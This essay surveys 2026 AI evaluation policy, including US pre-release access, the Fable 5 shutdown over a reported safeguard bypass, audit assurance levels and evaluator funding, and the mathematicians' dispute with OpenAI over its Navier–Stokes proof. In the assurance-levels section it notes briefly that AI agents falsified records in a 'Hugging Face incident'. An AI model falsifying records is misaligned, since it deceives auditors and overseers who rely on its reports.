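OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave no further details, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

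The public evidence does not show which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed its new agreement with METR the following month. The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Employees could have this fear even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because those who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are safe.

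The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but do not explicitly protect employees who talk to evaluators. A company could agree with its evaluators on written rules for what staff may share. It could also tell any employee accused of breaking those rules exactly what the accusation is, without publishing the confidential information.

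## Who can require evaluation, and who pays for it?

In early December 2026, no federal law required American developers to let outsiders evaluate an unreleased model. METR worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed. The European Union has a binding law, a few US states have narrower ones, and the White House has pressured companies without publishing its rules.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it asks for | What follows a refusal | Status in early December 2026 |
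|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under the June executive order | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities | Government access for up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | No stated penalty, but the government has used export controls against one developer | Reportedly complete, unpublished |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | A safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No stated penalty | First deadlines on 31 December |
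| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Risk assessment and, for those who sign the code, outside evaluation in most cases | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for the largest | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
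| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models, in tiers by size | Reports, annual audits and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules | A bill that its sponsors are rewriting |

All five deal with danger, and none would make a company disclose how often its model's scientific answers are right. A mathematician who wants that figure still has to rely on the company to volunteer it or on tests like First Proof.

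### Government access before release

The US government began by making separate agreements with developers. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in spring 2026 to supply models that have few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

President Trump signed a broader plan on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The public could wait considerably longer, because the 30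 days come before even a limited launch. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that other available models could do the same things, as did more than 100 cybersecurity leaders in an open letter.

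Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations.

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

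### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

Based on these events, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concluded that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can have it. The Center is a progressive think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already argued in June that the order established involuntary preapproval.

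An article in Just Security took the opposite view of the order. It pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt. This is a good argument about the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls, an existing power, against Anthropic rather than the order. A private agreement ended the shutdown.

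The shutdown is also imperfect evidence of a licence. Fable 5 was already on sale, the framework did not yet exist, and the immediate cause was a reported flaw in the safeguards. A White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them, so the company may have resisted some request. But resisting that request is different from refusing a test before release, and OpenAI did what the government asked, so no public case clearly shows what happens to a developer that refuses such a test.

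A company deciding whether to refuse will nevertheless remember what happened to Anthropic. For it, the framework may work much like a licence, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally protect an applicant. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

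The government could publish more without revealing its tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants public thresholds and deadlines. She cites encryption export rules as a precedent. They stated the key length that would trigger controls, so companies knew their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could name the cyber abilities that trigger a review.

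### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, most of them American companies. Its director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

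The Trump administration lifted the block on 11 October, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change the next day. By then the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that access would continue but acknowledged that Britain relied on another country's technology. The US government had been able to keep these models from the institute even though, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates them.

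### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with President Trump. He called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would both check that these controls work, and an independent board committee would oversee everything.

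The companies accepted dates for these steps in December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have the board committee meet. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

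Each company sets its own minimum standards. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on best practices. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. A company would keep its promise whether it hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review or gave a hostile expert full access. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her reading of the accord is right. OpenAI could perhaps meet the December deadline with the agreements it signed in November, despite their restrictions.

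### Laws in force and a bill in Congress

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the most direct power to require an evaluation. Under the Act, developers must assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to use independent evaluators unless their model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that withhold access. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported.

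California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but may report that they used none. New York's RAISE Act requires similar reporting. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

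The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create national requirements for developers of frontier models. PolicyRisk explains that a developer would count as large if it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, and as very large if those figures were $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would therefore need an annual audit, but it would not have to hire a licensed verifier, as very large developers would.

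The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The verifier would judge whether the plan is good enough to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable, including the risk from models the company uses only internally. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the fines of up to $1 million a day are for failing to report incidents and risks.

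Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan instead outlined a revision that would let officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards and would preserve stricter state laws, which the July version would have overridden. The new text was still unreleased ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session starts on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

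### Four levels of assurance

A law that requires an audit must also specify how thorough the audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what an evaluator can see and do.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice that existed in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI in general.
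- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word, and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked. The paper considers neither this level nor the next feasible yet.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

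The top level would be hard to reach even at an honest company, because AI agents can falsify records, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

Audits at any level would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditors would choose their own measures, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board would see the full report, and the public would see a summary. Since a model can change within days, auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of them no longer held. For example, if an auditor concluded that a company's monitors covered every agent and the company then introduced a new kind of agent, readers could no longer rely on that conclusion until someone checked again.

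The paper also proposes accrediting auditors at different tiers, with endorsements for specialties. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit. Congress created the Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, because it no longer trusted accountants to regulate themselves. The government would have final approval over the new body's standards.

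Brundage and colleagues also propose ways to create demand for audits without a general mandate. Governments could require any company that sells them AI to be audited and to carry explicit insurance against AI risks.

### A self-regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution in July 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Hassabis wanted testing to be rigorous but able to adapt as models change. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment.

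FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokers. A firm must generally join before it can sell securities to the public. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules.

A close copy for AI would need a law barring companies from selling frontier models unless they were members. The body could then hire specialists at industry salaries, replace a test as soon as newer models made it obsolete, and suspend a developer that failed. Without such a law, a developer that disliked its result could leave. Rubio-Licht objects that the industry's pledges give evaluators no such leverage. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told her that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to report failures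 to the people affected, and a duty to fix those failures.

Elon Musk suggested that companies, including three or four from China, test one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and computing power that many evaluators lack. But they would benefit from a competitor's failure, and they could also all agree to be lenient with one another.

A US-led body would have little power over Chinese developers. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international one. It would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists also wanted these systems to start out disconnected from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent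 incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than signs of an existential danger. But containment standards and shared incident reports are also common remedies for engineering failures. It is less clear how the body would make a government admit an incident it wanted to hide.

### Who pays the evaluator

Developers can pay evaluators most easily because they have both money and computing power. But an evaluator that earns a fifth of its income from each of five developers could lose that fifth over one harsh report, and the other four developers might hesitate to hire it.

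The FRONTIER Act would leave the largest developers to hire their own verifiers and would rely on licensing to discourage leniency. A verifier that approved a bad safety plan could lose its licence and all five clients, which is worse than losing one client by rejecting the plan. This works only if the government notices the bad approval. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years.

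An evaluator funded by donors doesn't have to fear losing a client, but it may still need free credit from developers to do its work. METR depends on such credit despite having funding commitments of about $71 million. If it had to pay every week for as much computing as its Hugging Face investigation used (about $400,000), it would spend about $21 million a year. The $71 million would then last less than three and a half years, even if METR paid no salaries.

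Under a levy, every developer would pay into a fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so no company could punish a critic by withholding its fee. Even a small levy could raise a useful amount. A developer that just met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold would have spent about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A 0.1% levy on the AI spending of three such developers would raise about $10 million a year, as much as the entire budget of the US government's evaluation centre. The fund's board could still favour lenient evaluators if the industry controlled it.

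A state can fund evaluation from taxes, but its evaluators then depend on politicians for their budget. A levy overseen by a board independent of both companies and ministers looks like the best protection for regular evaluations. Philanthropy would still be useful for questions that neither industry nor government wants to ask.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Developers may end up writing the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* warned that government tests could help companies obstruct open-source competitors. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, replies that licensed verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. But competition could just as easily reward leniency if developers choose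 their own verifiers. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers.

Evaluation could also cost small developers too much. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical in which only three firms are qualified to inspect and each appointment takes nine months to get, and argues that such a shortage would work like a ban. The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds exempt most small companies, and the bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether there are enough assessors. But the thresholds could also let a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply escape the strictest checks.

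Delay matters most if foreign rivals do not face it. Thirty days is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks, but they can plan for a review with a fixed deadline. Anthropic had no way to plan for a 19-day shutdown of a product its customers were already using. Another article in Just Security argues that the June order laid good foundations for reviewing models but should have made the review binding.

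The most serious objection to government control is that it could be abused for political ends. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could demand concessions from a company before approving its model, and that these could come to restrict free speech. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other. It proposes public disclosure, court review and congressional power to overrule restrictions.

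Private verifiers would reduce this risk because the government would not do the testing itself, though the Commerce Department could still threaten the verifiers' licences. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private audits are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, leaves routine assessment to the verifiers but lets the government restrict a model when catastrophe is imminent. A company could challenge the restriction through administrative review and, within limits, in court.

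## Why did mathematicians and AI companies fall out in 2026?

No frontier AI law gives scientists a say in how a company uses its models in their field, so mathematicians made their demands of the companies publicly. In June 2026, a working group issued a measured list of recommendations. In September, OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics with an unreleased model. A mathematician who had been using OpenAI's own tools on closely related work complained that the company had raced him, and thousands of mathematicians signed a protest within days.

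### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

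The group began with values that it believes mathematicians share. A proof should show why a result is true as well as that it is true. Named people should take the credit for it and answer for its mistakes. Nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it, and mathematicians should choose their own questions. The group thinks AI threatens all of these. Even when a proof is formalised so that a computer can check it, errors can remain, because someone has to translate between the computer's definitions and the concepts mathematicians have in mind. If that translation is wrong, every step can pass the check even though the proof is of the wrong statement.

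The group believes researchers should disclose the AI and computing power they use, take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers, and not name an AI system as an author. It also believes they should find the human sources left uncredited in a model's output, and say in the paper if they cannot.

Mathematical societies and funders should set rules for publishing AI-assisted work and insist on peer review. They should provide legal help to mathematicians negotiating with companies and support public laboratories that do not depend on industry funding. The group wants governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal rights, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

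The group had the least influence over companies, and acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It objected to how companies use mathematics in advertising and training. In advertising, they present success at particular mathematical tasks as a sign of general reasoning ability. In training, they can generate a practically unlimited supply of problems and reward a model for each formal proof that passes, because a computer can check the proofs without human help. Companies hope that the skill will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. A mathematician who contributes to a public library of formal proofs may therefore be helping to build a general-purpose model that someone else uses for warfare or surveillance.

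Alper and colleagues ask that collaborations between mathematicians and companies meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another, and that employees and contributors be free to speak openly about company policy. Under the first request, a company that announced a theorem would have to disclose its tools and computing power, credit earlier work precisely, name the people responsible for any errors, and publish in a peer-reviewed journal as well as on its blog. It would also need consent before training a model on anyone's work.

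But the group did not ask companies to avoid open problems, or suggest what a company should do when it learns that someone else is close to a solution. It also had no way to penalise companies, except that mathematicians could choose other tools and partners and funders could favour projects in line with the declaration. Three months later, OpenAI faced the situation the declaration had not covered.

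### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by the constant density), ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and f an outside force such as gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning the equations predict an infinite speed somewhere in the fluid after a finite time. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short while, but nobody could say what happens later. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million. If ν is zero, the equations become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

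The institute accepts four kinds of answer, and two of them allow an outside force as long as it is smooth and fades with distance. Most specialists ignored that option and studied fluids with no outside force. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years working out how to design a force that makes a fluid blow up, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*.

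On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and it published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post with the same title, the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its new model to work on all those still open. The agents had a proof of the Navier–Stokes result after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

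About 10,000 agents were working on the problem by the final stage. They produced about 130 billion tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, said the company had spent roughly 1,000 times as much as on its earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*.

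The proof uses an outside force. It therefore solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but leaves open the version that most specialists care about, in which f is zero. On 17 September three mathematicians proved that nobody can extend OpenAI's method to that version, because the blow-up disappears when the force does. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

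### Buckmaster's accusations

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released three papers. They had worked for about a year with models from several companies, including OpenAI's Codex, which Buckmaster paid for from his research funds. They built on the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to prove that solutions to three sets of equations, including the Euler equations, can blow up under a smooth force.

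Buckmaster published a four-page statement with the papers. He said that OpenAI had turned to the problem only after hearing about their work, and had then pressed him to accept publication terms that he did not want. The order of events matters to his case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their central result, with every draft in Codex |
| 22 August | They finish checking it by computer |
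| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI to correct the rumour |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI discuss publication |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces its result |

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We were curious if ours could do it too." The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which method the pair were using. Buckmaster argued that the approach was too specialised for anyone to reach in a few days from the problem statement alone. Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's.

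The similarity between the methods is only weak evidence against OpenAI. The Clay Institute's problem statement allows an outside force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already laid out how to use one. OpenAI's model had also shown that the Euler equations blow up without any force. That result is stronger than the pair's, and by Bubeck's account the model reached it by totally different means. But the model's Navier–Stokes proof does use a method similar to the pair's, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

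Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI later said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

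An anonymous Belgian researcher points out in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that removing someone's name from a conversation does not remove the mathematics. A de-identified session could still contain an original strategy or a sequence of lemmas. The drafts existed before training began, so such an influence is possible, but the dates do not show that it happened. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that it is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. He called for an independent investigation. An investigator with access to OpenAI's training data and logs could look for the sessions and read the first prompts, neither of which outsiders can do from the proof alone.

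The two sides also give different accounts of their calls on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that a model had simply been given the problem statement, but by the end had told him that a team had made several attempts with vast computing power and that another model had written the prompt. Bubeck later said the team lacked research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author, so it gives readers little help in judging the team's role. The Leiden group's rules on authorship and disclosure would have required more information.

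Buckmaster says OpenAI proposed two arrangements. He and Alpöge could publish their Euler result a day before OpenAI published its own proof, or Buckmaster alone could write up OpenAI's proof and credit the model. He says Bubeck twice asked him to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck denied ever asking for this on the pair's own work (his reply appears in Spanish in Perfil's *Un importante matemático denunció que OpenAI se apropió, sin permiso*). He said he had only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof, and that he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had used Anthropic's internal models. Buckmaster had told OpenAI that the collaboration was personal and independent of their employers.

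Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck acknowledged saying something similar about the risk of making unfounded accusations. He apologised for the wording, and said he had been trying to look out for Buckmaster and had retracted the remark immediately.

### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It had more than 7,200 signatures by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

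The medallists argue that mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, and they call problem-solving "a tool and proxy" for that goal. An open problem has been a good proxy because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve it, and they learned from the attempt even when they failed. AI companies use the same problems to demonstrate what their models can do, so a company can succeed by its own standard without anyone understanding more. The medallists warn that if companies solve problems in large numbers, they "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

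Economists describe a similar effect, Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The medallists also worry that a company that uses up open problems as benchmarks may damage the research that produces new ones.

The Navier–Stokes proof partly supports them. OpenAI's model met the Clay Institute's conditions by using a contrived force unlike anything in nature, so it solved the stated problem without addressing what interested most specialists. But the proof also led people to new understanding, as three mathematicians showed within ten days that the versions with and without a force are fundamentally different. One case is not enough to tell whether AI proofs will more often miss what interests specialists or lead to new understanding.

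The letter also raises concerns about attribution, plagiarism and rushed announcements, and about AI producing mathematics faster than people can check or understand it. OpenAI announced its result three days after its agents finished. The Clay Institute will not convene a committee to consider a solution until a journal has published it and two years have passed since the mathematical community accepted it. Buckmaster apologised for the state of his papers, one of which he called "AI slop", and said he had released them early because of OpenAI.

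Terence Tao, who signed the letter, wrote separately that even a rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers finish. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. Suppose a mathematician has a 50% chance of completing a proof alone and a 70% chance after discussing it with colleagues. If the discussion also brings a 40% risk that a company hears of the idea and finishes first, the mathematician's chance of finishing first falls to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). A mathematician who cares about being first would then do better to keep quiet, even though sharing the idea makes a proof more likely overall.

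Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. He now wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society", as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. In the same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before OpenAI's announcement.

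### Replies to the letter

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he says mathematicians range from those who value understanding mainly as a means to solving problems to those who value problems mainly as a means to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he worries that the letter implies a large fraction of mathematicians, including him, have the wrong temperament.

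He does accept the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This did not prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials.

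He did not know that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. People can evidently still learn from a problem that another person or a machine has already solved, if they have a reason to try it themselves. Professional mathematicians may lose that reason if a published solution means they can no longer get credit for their own.

Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models and free use of others, but the company has never paid him. He adds that AI's success has removed one of the main motivations for his group's research, which aimed to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it.

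Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding change. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later accepted computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and is too long for any one person to absorb fully. Because mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, Nguyen sees a verified machine proof as one more tool. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery too.

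Nguyen is persuasive about using theorems that one does not understand, but less so when he compares mathematics with navigation. He writes that finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that GPS has made the old skill unnecessary. GPS tells sailors where their ship is, which is all they want from it. A verified proof assures mathematicians that a theorem is true, which is enough for some, but the medallists want more from a proof.

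M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but was "completely dissatisfied" with their letter. Doğan finds it naive to complain that companies have commercial aims, especially after prominent mathematicians such as Tao encouraged their colleagues to engage with AI. Mathematicians' own institutions also reward output. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs depend on their publication lists. Doğan argues that it would be strange to build such a system over decades and then blame machines for efficiently producing what it rewards. Doğan thinks the medallists wasted a chance to press universities to change this.

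The same criticism applies to the Leiden Declaration, though less strongly. Alper and colleagues present it as a complement to the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which discourages judging researchers by the journals they publish in. But they do not recommend that departments stop counting papers.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI is about whether OpenAI trained its model on his Codex sessions and whether the company's first prompts suggested using a force. These are factual questions that OpenAI's records could probably answer. The medallists predict that if models solve problems en masse, mathematicians will be left with fewer new ideas. That is also a factual claim, but testing it would take years and require evidence about what people learn and how they train, as well as what models can prove.

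Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Nguyen would welcome a correct, computer-checked proof as an addition to mathematics even if no human would ever understand it, whereas someone who thinks the whole purpose of mathematics is understanding might see little value in it. Gowers's reply suggests that mathematicians need not agree on this. Doğan shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for, and mainly disagrees with them about who needs to change.

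Even if an investigation found that OpenAI had used nothing but a rumour, mathematicians would still disagree about whether it treated Buckmaster fairly. Some would think it wrong for a company to race its own customer, and others would see ordinary competition. Academic custom lets anyone attempt an open problem, but it developed among rivals who could not put thousands of agents to work on a rumour the day they heard it. AGMAI has since objected to companies testing closed models on open problems at all. Its position would rule out such a race wherever the company got the idea.

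## Does AI complement scientists or displace them?

A tool complements scientists when it makes their work more valuable, and displaces them when it does the work in their place. The more than 700 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 did both. The papers took work away from people trying to solve the problems they covered, and created work for people able to explain the solutions. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept at the release, because many of the problems he was working on had been solved at once. He soon recovered, and now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time sharing knowledge with other scientists, teachers and the public. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University finds that the ideas in AI proofs are hard to see, so somebody has to rewrite the proofs. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of Guardian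 reporting, includes both mathematicians' reactions.

Mathematicians disagree about which effect will be larger. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at a July congress in Philadelphia. A fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways and seemed to expect it to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, was confident that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. The interviews predate the Navier–Stokes proof and the October papers, so some of those who expected AI to complement mathematicians may have changed their minds.

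### What happens when proving becomes instant

Suppose a project needs six weeks of proving and four weeks of checking and writing. If AI makes the proving instant, the project takes four weeks instead of ten. But a mathematician may find a machine's proof harder to check and explain than their own. If this doubles the time spent checking and writing, the project takes eight weeks, which saves only a fifth of the time. If checking and writing take two and a half times as long, the project takes ten weeks, the same as without AI.

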